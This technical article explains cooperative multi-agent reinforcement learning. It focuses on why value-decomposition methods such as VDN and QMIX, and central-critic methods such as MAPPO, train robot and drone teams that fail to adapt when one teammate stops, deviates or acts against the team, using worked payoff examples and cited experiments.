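# Why centrally trained cooperative policies break when one teammate deviates

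## How cooperative teams are trained, and how a teammate can deviate

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents to work as a team by trial and error. An agent is anything that receives observations and selects actions, such as a robot, a drone or a unit in a computer game. All team members receive the same numerical reward, and training adjusts their behavior to raise the total reward. A team trained this way can score close to the maximum and still do badly when one member stops behaving as it did in training.

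Suppose two robots have been trained to carry a table across a room, one at each end. Over thousands of practice runs, each has learned when to lift, turn and speed up to suit the other. If one stops halfway across, the other could still slowly drag the table the rest of the way. But it never had to do that in practice, so it may keep lifting and turning at the usual moments even though its partner has stopped.

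Zeng, Matoses Gimenez and colleagues (2025) tested this case with drones in *Decentralized Aerial Manipulation of a Cable-Suspended Load using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Three drones carried a basket on one-meter cables, and the researchers switched one off in flight. They compared two learned controllers that had done about equally well in training. With the first, each drone received only its own state, the load's position and orientation, and the target. With the second, it also received the other drones' states. After the failure, the first controller kept the load under control with a position error of 0.67 m. The second oscillated so strongly that the disabled drone, hanging below the load, repeatedly hit the ground, and the position error was 1.50 m. These errors come from single runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Still, the controller with more information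 about its teammates coped worse with losing one, which the researchers could not have predicted from the training scores.

### One reward, several partial views

The usual mathematical model of such a team is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, described in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2026). At each time step the world is in some state $s$, and each of the $n$ agents selects an action $a_i$. These actions form the joint action $\mathbf{a} = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$. The world then moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $T(s, \mathbf{a}, s')$, the whole team receives one reward $R(s, \mathbf{a})$, and each agent receives its own observation $o_i$, which usually reveals only part of the state. Since one observation is often not enough to choose a good action, each agent keeps a history $h_i$ of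 its past actions and observations.

A policy is the rule by which an agent selects actions. Written $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$, it gives the probability of each action after each history. The policies of all members make up the joint policy:

$$\pi(\mathbf{a} \mid \mathbf{h}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$$

Under the product form, each agent acts only on its own history. If a robot's partner stops, the robot can learn this only from its own observations.

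The return is the sum of the rewards over a run, usually with later rewards counted for less: $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Training aims at a joint policy with the highest expected return, $J(\pi)$. To get there, most methods also estimate action values. For a single agent, as Wong, Bäck and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, explain, the action value is the return to expect from taking a certain action in a certain state and following the policy from then on. The team version is

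$$Q^{\pi}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k r_{t+k} \;\middle|\; \mathbf{h}_t = \mathbf{h},\ \mathbf{a}_t = \mathbf{a},\ \text{all agents follow } \pi \text{ afterwards}\right]$$

An action value learned under $\pi$ is correct for a team in which everyone follows $\pi$, but it may be badly wrong for any other team. For example, lifting one end of the table is worth a lot if the other robot lifts too, and very little if it stands still.

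### Why teams train centrally and run separately

When several agents learn at once, the best policy for each agent changes whenever the others change theirs. Wong and colleagues call this the moving-target problem. A central training program, which normally runs in a simulator, can ease the problem because it has access to the whole team's observations and actions.

At deployment that access is often missing or too slow to use. The number of joint actions also grows exponentially with the size of the team. Ten agents with five actions each have almost ten million joint actions, while each agent alone has only five to compare. On a small onboard computer, Zeng and colleagues found that a conventional central controller needed 78 milliseconds per decision for three drones and 267 for six, while their learned policy needed 6 milliseconds regardless of the number of drones.

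The common compromise is centralized training with decentralized execution (CTDE), in which the team learns with team-wide information and each agent then acts only on its own observations. Lee, Sathish and Kim (2026) argue in *Position* that this leaves the team with no channel for coordination during execution, and that more training cannot add one. Their argument concerns systems such as warehouses, where a central monitor already has the data. It applies less well where agents can get information about each other through the task itself. In the drone experiment, the load serves as a kind of channel because every drone can sense how the basket moves when another drone pulls on it or fails to.

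CTDE methods fall into two main families. The first, value decomposition, learns a team value function built from a separate value function for each agent. Value decomposition networks (VDN) add the individual values. A later method, QMIX, combines them more flexibly but requires that a rise in one agent's value never lower the team's. In both methods, during execution, each agent takes the action with the highest individual value, and the design ensures that these choices together form the joint action with the highest team value. Researchers call this requirement Individual-Global-Max (IGM).

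In actor-critic methods, each agent has an actor, which is its policy, and a separate critic estimates the value of the actions. The critic can use the whole team's observations and actions because it is used only during training. MADDPG, published in 2017, made this design popular and handles continuous actions such as steering angles. MAPPO, which limits how far a policy can change in one update, has largely replaced it. According to Amato, some form of MAPPO is now the most widely used method with a central critic.

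In both families, the estimates that guide learning come from the team as it is during training. A central critic, for example, estimates the joint value of the team's current policies. But central information may not be the only reason policies break when a teammate deviates. Amato points out that agents learning separately but simultaneously with the same algorithm often do about as well as those with a central critic, and that the two approaches are equivalent in theory under mild assumptions. These agents also train with one set of partners throughout, and could come to depend on them just as much.

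### Shared weights, self-play and conventions

Many teams use parameter sharing, in which one neural network controls all the agents. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are trained on the experience of every agent. Agents can still behave differently because their histories differ and because designers often add a label to the input that identifies the agent. Zeng and colleagues use this method for their drones. Parameter sharing saves data and computation, but it also means that each agent trains with teammates that are copies of itself, apart from the label.

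Training with a fixed set of partners leads to co-adaptation, in which agents come to fit each other's particular behavior, including their conventions. For example, the two robots carrying a table may have to get past a pillar in the middle of the room. Left and right are equally good routes as long as both robots take the same one. One training run may settle on left and a second, begun from different random numbers, on right. Each pair does well, but a robot from the first run paired with one from the second will push the table into the pillar, even though neither robot is faulty or unskilled.

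Researchers make this visible by exchanging partners. The self-play score is the return of agents with the partners they trained with, and the cross-play score is the return of agents with partners from a separate training run. If runs $A$ and $B$ produce the pairs $(\pi_1^A, \pi_2^A)$ and $(\pi_1^B, \pi_2^B)$, the cross-play gap for the first robot of run $A$ is

$$J(\pi_1^A, \pi_2^A) - J(\pi_1^A, \pi_2^B)$$

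A small gap indicates that the policy depends little on which training run produced its partner. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) uses cross-play more broadly and also includes partners trained by other algorithms. This is a harder test because those partners may differ in skill as well as in convention.

Zero-shot coordination is the task of cooperating with a stranger at the first attempt. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) separates it from ad hoc teamwork, where an agent may model its new partner and revise its strategy as they interact. In zero-shot coordination, the policy's weights are fixed after training. A policy that takes the whole history as input can still respond to a partner's behavior, provided that training rewarded it for doing so.

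### Four ways a teammate can deviate

A good team seldom fails while every member follows its trained policy. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports 25,000 runs in each of several environments, with only the starting positions randomized, and failures in at most 5.6 percent of them. The paper defines failure as a return more than two standard deviations below the average, so the figure counts runs that were unusually bad by the team's own standard.

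Teammate deviation is a different kind of surprise, in which one member departs from its trained policy and does not return to it. It can take four forms, which place quite different demands on the other teammates.

The simplest deviation is a teammate that stops working. In *Deep reinforcement learning of event-triggered communication and control for multi-agent cooperative transport* (Shibata, Jimbo and Matsubara, 2021), robots push a load together until one robot's motor fails after five seconds, and nobody tells the others when or where this happens. Unlike the table-carriers, these robots had encountered the failure in training. In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Aggregates of Minimalistic Robots* (2022), a robot that loses power also releases its gripper, so it does not become dead weight on the load. A stopped teammate can also disrupt the others. *Towards Fault Tolerance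 in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a group of pursuers in which the failed agent had been relaying messages between two others. Its failure cuts them off from each other, and its abnormal data distort the input to the networks of the agents that still work.

A teammate that acts at random still affects the environment, but its past behavior doesn't help the others predict its next action. They can do little except guard against it and take over its share of the work. Random partners are easy to produce and researchers often use them, but they are a narrow test because an agent can do well alongside one by ignoring it.

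A deviating teammate may still be trying to complete the task, and may be very good at it, but have different habits. *ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) produces such partners by giving an agent extra reward for certain events in the game. It keeps the ordinary reward as well so that the agent does not turn to sabotage. In a cooking game, this might produce an agent that tends to fetch plates and leaves the chopping to others. The team need not do any worse with such a partner if the other agents can adapt to it.

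The last form is a member trained to do harm, whose reward rises as the team's return falls. Unlike a random agent, it can learn which actions do the most damage to these particular teammates. Such members are an established subject of research, and *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites several studies of them, including work on "Byzantine" agents. The term comes from distributed computing, where it describes components that may behave in any way, including maliciously.

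Some real deviations do not fit neatly into one category. Zeng and colleagues also replaced one drone's policy with a conventional controller and commanded it to drag the load 0.7 m outward, then push it 0.3 m inward. The drone flew competently but worked against the team. Its two teammates held the load to within 0.28 m of the target position when they observed only the load and themselves, and to within 0.42 m when they observed every drone.

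### Measuring the failure to adapt

When a team loses a member, its return usually falls however well the remaining agents respond, so a drop in return alone is poor evidence of brittleness. The better measure is how much of the drop those agents could have avoided.

Let member $j$ switch from $\pi_j$ to some other policy $\tilde{\pi}_j$, and let $\pi_{-j}$ stand for the trained policies of everyone else. The best-response baseline is the highest return the others could reach given the deviation:

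$$B = \max_{\pi'_{-j}} J(\pi'_{-j}, \tilde{\pi}_j)$$

The total drop then splits into two parts:

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi_{-j}, \tilde{\pi}_j) = \underbrace{\big[J(\pi) - B\big]}_{\text{loss due to the deviation itself}} + \underbrace{\big[B - J(\pi_{-j}, \tilde{\pi}_j)\big]}_{\text{failure to adapt}}$$

If a team scores 100 before a fault and 30 after it, and the best possible response would have scored 60, then 40 of the 70 lost points were unavoidable and the other 30 were lost because the team failed to adapt. The unavoidable loss can be negative when a new member is better than the one they replaced.

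The unavoidable part can be large. With one of three drones gone, no controller can govern the basket's rotation around the line between the two remaining cables. Zeng and colleagues measured an orientation error after the failure of 50 degrees for the better controller and 73 for the worse, and some of that error was unavoidable. The 23-degree difference was avoidable, since both controllers had the same two drones to work with. Such a comparison gives a lower bound on the worse controller's failure to adapt, even when nobody has computed the best response.

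The effect of losing a teammate also depends on team size. *Decentralized Bi-Level Optimization for Cooperative Orbital Transportation of a Rigid Payload* (2026) simulates craft that move a shared payload in space and, after a fault, compute a new plan instead of relying on learned behavior. In fleets of four, when one craft fails, the rest often cannot produce the forces and torques needed to brake and steer the payload, a limit the paper describes as "physical rather than algorithmic". In fleets of eleven or more, the success rate changes little whether one, two or three craft fail. Physical limits are therefore less likely to explain why a learned team collapses after losing one member if the team is large.

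Wang and colleagues turn the baseline into a score by dividing an agent's return with each test partner by the return of an approximate best response trained for that partner. A score of 1 means that the agent did as well with the partner as the best response did. In a simulated football task, agents trained by self-play scored 0.20, while methods designed for unfamiliar partners scored between 0.66 and 0.81. Weak partners cannot explain the low self-play score, because the best responses earned much higher returns with the same partners.

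The measure understates the failure to adapt if the specialist's training falls short of the true optimum. It can also overstate that failure, because the specialist has practiced with the deviating partner, while a team struck by a sudden fault must first detect that something is wrong, which accounts for some of the gap. A ratio also makes sense only for positive returns. In **Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning**, the average returns are around −55 and −32, so a difference is safer there. For a hostile teammate, the baseline holds only against that one fixed attacker, because an attacker free to retrain could look for weaknesses in the new response.

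### Is this ordinary distribution shift?

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a policy was trained on and the data it meets in use. It causes problems for all kinds of learned systems, including single agents. *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (Qu, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) lists the gap between simulator and reality, errors in the model of the environment, and noise as the usual sources for cooperative teams. All three can occur even if no teammate changes.

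A deviating teammate might belong on that list. Wang and colleagues treat unfamiliar partners as a problem of generalization beyond the training distribution, though a unique one. On this view, the stopped robot leads its partner into situations that training never covered, and practice in a wider range of situations should help. But a deviation can also change what follows from an action in a familiar situation. The collision at the pillar is harder to explain as a lack of practice, because both robots know the room, have approached that pillar thousands of times, and see nothing new when they choose. Does the collision still come from missing experience, or does training a team together produce a weakness that more of the same experience would not fix?

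## What value decomposition makes each agent assume about its teammates

Value decomposition gives each agent a single ranking of its own actions for every situation it can observe, although the best action often depends on what a teammate does at the same moment. Training produces this ranking by averaging over what teammates did in the data, so a ranking that is right for the training team can be wrong for another.

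### One ranking for each agent

Let $Q_{\text{tot}}$ be the team value and $Q_i$ the individual value function of agent $i$. The IGM requirement is then

$$\arg\max_{\mathbf{a}} Q_{\text{tot}}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = \Big(\arg\max_{a_1} Q_1(h_1, a_1), \dots, \arg\max_{a_n} Q_n(h_n, a_n)\Big)$$

At deployment the agents use only their individual values. The team value, and any network that computes it, plays no further part.

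VDN meets the requirement by adding the individual values:

$$Q_{\text{tot}}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_i(h_i, a_i)$$

QMIX feeds them into a mixing network $f$, which also receives the state:

$$Q_{\text{tot}}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = f\big(Q_1(h_1, a_1), \dots, Q_n(h_n, a_n);\, s\big), \qquad \frac{\partial Q_{\text{tot}}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0$$

The condition on the right makes the mixing monotonic, and QMIX enforces it by keeping the mixing network's weights non-negative. QMIX can represent every value function VDN can, and more, but like VDN it cannot represent some that satisfy IGM. A later method, QPLEX, can represent all value functions that satisfy IGM.

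In each of these methods, an agent's ranking of its own actions still has to reflect its teammates somehow, because they affect the reward.

### How the training team's habits enter the values

Training adjusts the individual values until the team value comes as close as possible to a target. For state $s$ and joint action $\mathbf{a}$, the target is the reward plus the discounted value of the best joint action in the next state:

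$$y(s, \mathbf{a}) = r(s, \mathbf{a}) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{\mathbf{a}'} Q_{\text{tot}}(s', \mathbf{a}')\Big]$$

A sum of individual values usually can't match every target at once, so the fit is a compromise that gives more weight to combinations of actions that occur often in the data.

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization*, worked out where the compromise lands for VDN. By their Theorem 1, in the simple case where every agent observes the whole state, one round of fitting gives agent $i$ the value

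$$Q_i(s, a_i) = \mathbb{E}_{a_{-i} \sim p_D(\cdot \mid s)}\big[y(s, a_i, a_{-i})\big] - \frac{n-1}{n}\, \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{a} \sim p_D(\cdot \mid s)}\big[y(s, \mathbf{a})\big] + w_i(s)$$

Here $p_D$ is the frequency of actions in the data, and $a_{-i}$ are the teammates' actions. The first term is the average target for action $a_i$ over everything the teammates did in the data. The second is a baseline that is the same for all of the agent's actions. Without it, the sum of $n$ agents' averages would count the overall average $n$ times instead of once. The last term can move value between agents, but it sums to zero over the team and never changes an agent's choice.

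The theorem assumes that the agents producing the data acted independently and that every joint action had some chance of occurring. It also assumes that each agent can infer the full state from its own observation, which is rarely true of real teams. Wang, Ren and colleagues argue that without either assumption, such a formula is unlikely to exist.

The paper presents this result as a strength of VDN, and for credit assignment it is, because each agent gets credit for the difference its action makes, given what its teammates usually do. But "usually" here means during training. If a teammate changes its behavior afterward, the first term still averages over its old behavior.

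VDN can diverge unless its training data come from behavior close to the team's current policy. Wang, Ren and colleagues built a task with two agents and two states in which VDN's values grow without limit when the data come from uniformly random actions and the discount factor is above 0.8. Learning was stable when the data came from the team's current policy with a little random exploration. They also prove that, with little enough exploration, at least one stable solution gives the optimal policy. But training on such data also means that unusual behavior by a teammate hardly affects the average.

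### The lifting game

Suppose the two robots with the table each choose once between lifting and stopping. If both lift, the team gets 10. If only one lifts, the table tips and the team gets −10. If both stop, the table stays on the floor and the team gets 4. In the training data, each robot lifts 95 percent of the time, independently of the other.

With only one decision, the target is simply the reward. Lifting earns $0.95 \times 10 + 0.05 \times (-10) = 9.0$ on average, and stopping earns $0.95 \times (-10) + 0.05 \times 4 = -9.3$. The average over all the data is 8.085, and each agent's baseline is half of that, about 4.04. So the fitted values are

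$$Q_i(\text{lift}) = 9.0 - 4.04 = 4.96, \qquad Q_i(\text{stop}) = -9.3 - 4.04 = -13.34$$

Adding the two agents' values gives VDN's estimate for each joint action:

| Joint action | Share of the data | True value | VDN's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both lift | 90.25% | 10 | 9.9 |
| One lifts, one stops | 9.5% | −10 | −8.4 |
| Both stop | 0.25% | 4 | −26.7 |

The estimates are close for everything the team does regularly. For the safe fallback, which makes up one data point in 400, the estimate is wrong by more than 30 points and has the wrong sign. Because VDN adds the robots' values together, it has to treat a stop as changing the reward by the same amount whether or not the other robot also stops. The data contain many cases in which one robot stops and the reward falls by 20, so VDN estimates that the second stop lowers the reward by nearly as much, but it actually raises the reward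 by 14.

More runs with the same mix of actions would not change the estimate, because the formula depends on how often each action occurs. If the robots lifted and stopped equally often, the estimate for both stopping would be −4.5, which is much closer to the true value of 4 but still negative. In general, the true value of both stopping exceeds the estimate by $34p^2$, where $p$ is the share of the time each robot lifts, so the estimate gets worse as the team lifts more reliably. The 34 is the difference between the change in points when the second robot stops (+14) and the change when the first one stops (−20).

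If one robot stops for good, the other should stop too, for a reward of 4. But its value for lifting is 18.3 points higher than for stopping, so it lifts and the team gets −10. That is 14 points below the best-response baseline, even though the values that caused the failure to adapt fit the training data very well.

Trained networks behave in much the same way. In *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Bhustali, Morato and colleagues (2026) ran VDN on the Climb Game, a standard test in which two agents each choose among three actions. The best joint action gives a reward of 11 and a more forgiving one gives 7, but if one agent plays its part of the first and the other plays its part of the second, the reward is −30. Their best VDN run settled on a joint action with a reward of 6 and estimated its value at 5.99. It estimated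 the joint actions with rewards of 7 and 11 at −7.67 and −8.95. Checking only the estimate for the chosen joint action would not have revealed these errors.

### What a more flexible mixer can and cannot fix

QMIX does not have to assign the same penalty to every stop, so it can fit the game's payoffs more closely. It still cannot fully represent what *MAVEN* (Mahajan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) calls nonmonotonic value functions, in which an agent's ranking of its own actions depends on what its teammates do. The lifting game is nonmonotonic because lifting is better if the partner lifts, and stopping is better if the partner stops.

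A monotonic mixer can't express this within one observation. Once $Q_i(\text{lift})$ is higher than $Q_i(\text{stop})$, replacing a stop with a lift can never lower the team value, whatever the partner does. The mixer must therefore assign lifting alone at least as high a value as both stopping. With the same data as before, its best fit gives both cases the same value, about −9.6. That is a great improvement on −26.7, but it doesn't change the robot's decision. The same constraint prevents the mixer from representing "do this only if my teammate does not", the rule a backup needs.

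Mahajan and colleagues also show that the limit can lower a team's score even when everyone cooperates. In one of their games, two agents each choose action A, B or C. Choosing A together scores 10.4, combining A with B scores 0, and every other combination scores 10. When trained on all combinations equally often, QMIX valued A–A at 6.08 and C–C at 11.87, so the team chose C–C and scored 10 instead of 10.4. They also prove that, for a fixed amount of training, more random exploration can make QMIX less likely to find the best joint action, which is a risk when random exploration is used to prepare agents for deviating teammates.

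Their remedy, MAVEN, draws a shared random signal at the start of each run and makes all the agents' values depend on it. Each signal gives the team a different way of playing. In a ten-step game where QMIX got stuck at 10 points, MAVEN reached the maximum of 13. Because the signal stays fixed for the whole run, the team can commit to one plan, but the signal alone does not make an agent change plans when a partner drops out halfway.

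Methods that can represent every value function allowed by IGM avoid the estimation error. Wang, Ren and colleagues prove that, under the same assumption about observations, these methods converge to the optimal values whatever the mix of data, as long as every joint action has some chance of appearing in it. In the lifting game, such a method would correctly learn that both agents stopping is worth 4.

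The robot would still lift, because the correct value is in the team function, which the agents don't use at deployment. IGM requires only that each agent's top choice be right when all the other agents make their top choices. Lifting is also the sensible choice for a robot that cannot tell whether its partner has stopped, since the partner almost always lifts.

The target used in all these methods adds a further assumption. The term $\max_{\mathbf{a}'} Q_{\text{tot}}(s', \mathbf{a}')$ is the value of the next state if the *whole team* takes the best joint action there. An agent can learn from data that its partner just stopped cooperating, but the target is still computed as though the partner will cooperate from the next step on. This assumption is most wrong when the deviation lasts.

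### Redundancy without backup

A team with spare capacity should be able to lose a member without much harm, provided the others have learned to step in. For example, if any one of four pumps can keep a plant running, the remaining operators can make up for one who stops working.

Bhustali and colleagues analyze this with a small reliability game. Two machine components have failed, and each is assigned to one of two agents. Each agent can repair its component or do nothing, and the repairs cost $c_1$ and $c_2$. In a series system, the team pays a large penalty $c_f$ unless both components work. In a parallel system, one working component is enough, so the best plan is to repair only the one that is cheaper to fix.

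Bhustali and colleagues fit VDN with all four joint actions weighted equally and find that each agent's preference for repairing is $c_f/2 - c_i$ in both systems. Both agents therefore repair in either case, which is correct for the series system and wasteful for the parallel one. The paper also argues that monotonic mixing cannot represent the best joint action in the parallel system, but its proof shows only that monotonic mixing cannot reproduce all four rewards exactly. A monotonic mixer can still select the best joint action if one agent prefers repairing and the other prefers waiting.

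This waste protects the team: if both agents always repair, losing one leaves the other in place. But equal weighting is unusual, because a trained team generates most of its own data, and that changes the result. Suppose a repair loses the team 10 points, a failure loses it 100, and agent 2 repairs 95 percent of the time. By Theorem 1, doing nothing loses agent 1 an expected 5 points, while repairing loses it 10, so agent 1 learns to do nothing. This is efficient while agent 2 keeps repairing. If agent 2 stops, agent 1 could still limit the loss to 10 points by repairing, but it has learned to do nothing, so the team loses 100.

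Bhustali and colleagues also trained teams on a larger version with four components, one agent per component, and repairs and inspections spread over time. On average, teams trained with the decentralized methods spent 0.3 percent more than a near-optimal central planner when all four components had to work, and 10.3 percent more when one was enough. Value decomposition did worst in the most redundant system, where its better method spent about 12.5 percent more than the planner. But the best actor-critic method still spent 6.3 percent more, so decomposition can't be the only cause of the extra spending. These results show that redundancy makes cooperation harder to learn, but every agent followed its trained policy, so they don't measure what happens when an agent drops out.

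In the system that needs only one working component, the best actor-critic team learned to let the two most expensive components decay. Agents 1 and 2 repaired theirs every five steps, at staggered times, while agents 3 and 4 never did anything. Each agent observed only its own component, so agents 3 and 4 would have seen no change if agents 1 and 2 had stopped making repairs, and would presumably have stayed idle.

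In *The Representational Capacity of Action-Value Networks for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Castellini, Oliehoek and colleagues (2019) studied a starker case, the Platonia Dilemma, in which a team wins only if exactly one member sends a telegram. With six agents and random training data, each agent has a better chance of winning if it stays idle, because one of the other five is more likely to be the sole sender. Under Theorem 1, VDN assigns a value of 2.8 to "nobody sends" and 2.1 to "exactly one sends", although the true values are 0 and 6. Castellini and colleagues also tried richer decompositions, including ones that value the actions of two or three agents together, and all of them overestimated the value of nobody sending.

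*Action-Graph Policies* (Gupta, Hare and colleagues, 2026) traces such failures to independent execution itself. Suppose exactly two of five drones must climb to relay messages. If each drone decides independently and climbs with the same probability, the team gets it right at most 34.6 percent of the time, however good its value function is. This limit applies to interchangeable agents, and a team can do better by fixing roles in advance. If drones 1 and 2 always climb, the team succeeds every time, but it now depends on those two drones and fails when drone 1 breaks down.

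The paper's own method lets agents exchange information about all their available actions just before they choose. It succeeds in 80 to 95 percent of runs on coordination tasks where other methods succeed in 10 to 25 percent. It requires a communication channel at deployment, which many of the teams discussed so far don't have.

### Can memory make up for it?

Most implementations of VDN and QMIX give each agent a recurrent neural network, which carries a summary of past observations and actions from one step to the next, so an agent's choice can depend on more than its current observation. A robot that has watched its partner stand still for ten seconds has a different history from one whose partner is lifting. VDN and QMIX both allow it to rank its actions differently in the two cases, because the monotonic limit applies only within one history.

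The objection is correct, though limited. Value decomposition does not make it impossible for agents to adapt when a teammate deviates.

Memory helps an agent respond to a teammate's deviation only if three conditions hold. First, the deviation has to leave a trace in what the agent observes, as it did for the drones, which felt the load shift, but not for the idle repair agents. Second, the agent has to observe that trace before it decides. At the pillar both robots choose at the same moment, so neither has seen the other's move. Third, the agent has to have learned the right response in training. With histories in place of states, the average in Theorem 1 is taken over what teammates did in the data after similar histories. (The theorem does not strictly cover histories, but the fitting works the same way.) If a partner that stopped in training nearly always started again one step later,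 the average still describes a partner that lifts, and the value of lifting stays high even after a stop. Whether memory helps in repeated play of the lifting game therefore depends on how long partners stayed stopped in training.

When agents have memory, much of the problem therefore lies in their training data rather than in the form of the value function. They could learn to adapt if that data included long deviations, but the usual data gives them little incentive to use this capacity.

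### Relative overgeneralization

The averaging described so far favors cooperation because the training team already cooperates. Early in training, the same averaging can discourage it. If each robot in the lifting game lifts only 30 percent of the time, lifting earns −4 on average and stopping earns −0.2, so both learn to lift even less often. Below a tipping point of 41 percent, the team drifts toward the outcome worth 4 and never reaches the one worth 10.

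Researchers call this relative overgeneralization. Agents avoid a good joint action because it scored badly when their teammates were not yet doing their part. *Deep Coordination Graphs* (Böhmer, Kurin and Whiteson, 2020) illustrates it with two hunters who have cornered a dangerous animal. They succeed if they attack together, but a hunter who attacks alone is injured. If each hunter's partner behaves randomly at first, both may learn never to attack.

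In the paper's test of this, eight agents hunted eight prey on a small grid. Two adjacent agents that tried to catch a prey together earned 10 points, and an agent that tried alone paid a penalty in points. VDN did as well as the paper's own method when there was no penalty, became unreliable as the penalty grew, and failed completely from a penalty of 1.5 points. At 2 points, QMIX and a method in which agents learn separately also scored zero.

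The method that solved the task, deep coordination graphs, learns a value for each pair of agents' actions, so it can distinguish attacking together from attacking alone, but the agents must exchange messages every time they choose an action. Böhmer and colleagues also tested it on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), the field's most common benchmark, in which a team of units fights a scripted enemy. It had no clear advantage over VDN there, and they conclude that SMAC probably does not involve relative overgeneralization. Good scores on SMAC are therefore weak evidence that a method can handle decisions that are rewarded only if a teammate joins in.

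Much recent work tries to find these risky joint optima. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, repeats the decomposition in rounds, each of which must improve on the previous round's joint action. In an older approach, called optimism, agents give less weight to disappointing results than to good ones. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces optimism from early methods that weakened negative updates to current policy-gradient algorithms, and connects it to the theory of risk-seeking decisions.

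Such methods leave teams more exposed to a deviating teammate in the sense that a team that has learned to attack the animal will lose more return when a partner is absent than a team that never attacks. But the team that never attacks was already scoring nothing, so this difference is weak evidence about how well either team adapts.

The effect on adaptation probably depends on how a method finds the optimum. A fully optimistic method ignores every bad result and gives each action the value it has when the partner responds perfectly. In the lifting game that means 10 for lifting and 4 for stopping. The fallback now has its proper value, but the agent's values no longer include the −10 for lifting alone, which is the result when a partner does not cooperate. Deep coordination graphs keep this kind of information because they store the value of attacking alone separately, and an agent that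 receives messages could act on it. On this reasoning, optimism should make a team more vulnerable to a teammate who deviates, while a richer value function should not. Replacing one member in teams trained each way would test this directly, but no one seems to have done so.

### Central critics average over teammates too

Actor-critic methods such as MAPPO have this problem too, even though a central critic can take the full joint action as input and learn all the values in the lifting game correctly, including the 4 for both stopping.

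The trouble comes when the critic's values reach the actors. In a basic method of this type, training changes agent $i$'s policy in proportion to the critic's value for the joint actions that occur. Averaged over many runs, the update is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a_i \sim \pi_i}\Big[\nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)\; \mathbb{E}_{a_{-i} \sim \pi_{-i}}\big[Q(\mathbf{h}, a_i, a_{-i})\big]\Big]$$

The inner average is over the teammates' current behavior. If both robots lift 95 percent of the time, it is 9.0 for lifting and −9.3 for stopping, the same values VDN produced before subtracting its baseline. The critic has the right value for the fallback, but the actor learns almost nothing from it. Earlier theoretical work cited by Bhustali and colleagues found that central critics average over the other agents explicitly and separate critics do so implicitly.

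Their Climb Game results fit this account. When both agents choose at random, the third action looks best to each of them, because either of the first two could lose them 30. If both choose the third action, the reward is 5. From there, one agent can switch and raise the reward to 6, then the other can switch and raise it to 7. After that, any change by one agent alone lowers it. A basic actor-critic method with a central critic often ended at 7. Two methods that select the joint action as a unit reached the reward of 11 every time.

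Wang, Deng and Ren (2025), in *Multi-Agent Cross-Entropy Method with Monotonic Nonlinear Critic Decomposition*, describe a related problem, the centralized-decentralized mismatch. If one agent acts badly, the joint value falls, and the update pushes its teammates away from their own actions, even good ones. To prevent this, they sample many joint actions and train the actors only on those with the highest value. This protects good agents from a bad teammate's influence during training. Like optimism, though, it also removes cases where a teammate acted badly from the actors' training, so the actors get less practice responding to them. They study learning within one team and make no claim about deviations after training.

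An agent that must choose without knowing what its teammates will do has to average over their possible actions in some way. VDN adds a further error because its team value is wrong for rare combinations of actions. Both families of methods depend on how the training partners behaved.

### A robust version of the requirement

If the average describes the wrong team, one response is to train for the worst case instead. Qu and colleagues do this for value decomposition. They define a set $\mathcal{P}$ of possible environments around the one used in training and require the agents' choices to be best for the worst environment in the set. Their condition, distributionally robust IGM, is

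$$\Big(\arg\max_{a_1} Q_1^{\text{rob}}(h_1, a_1), \dots, \arg\max_{a_n} Q_n^{\text{rob}}(h_n, a_n)\Big) \subseteq \arg\max_{\mathbf{a}}\, \inf_{P \in \mathcal{P}} Q_{\text{tot}}^{P}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})$$

If each agent prepares for its own worst case, their choices may not combine into the joint action the robust team would choose, because the environment that is worst for one agent may not be the worst for the team. Qu and colleagues prove that the condition holds if all the agents' values refer to the same environment, the one that is worst for the team at that joint action. VDN, QMIX and QTRAN, another decomposition method, can all be trained this way. If the real environment is in the set, the robust team value never exceeds the true one.

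In a simulation of heating and cooling in buildings, agents trained in one setting were tested in a different climate and season. The normalized return rose from 0.44 to 0.63 for VDN, from 0.48 to 0.52 for QMIX, and from 0.65 to 0.73 for QTRAN. On a SMAC map with noise added to the observations, a small allowance for uncertainty raised the win rate, but a large one lowered it.

The guarantee concerns the environment, and a deviating teammate is a poor fit for it. The set $\mathcal{P}$ describes what may happen *after* the team has taken a given joint action. The robust target still assumes that at the next step all agents will choose the best joint action together:

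$$r(s, \mathbf{a}) + \gamma \inf_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{h}' \sim P}\Big[\max_{\mathbf{a}'} Q(\mathbf{h}', \mathbf{a}')\Big]$$

A teammate with different habits, or a hostile one, breaks that assumption without any change in the environment. A broken motor is a borderline case. It counts as a change in the environment because the robot's policy still commands a lift, but the lift doesn't happen. However, the sets that Qu and colleagues use allow only a limited change in the probabilities at each step, and a motor that never responds can change the outcome almost completely. A set wide enough to include it would make the method too cautious.

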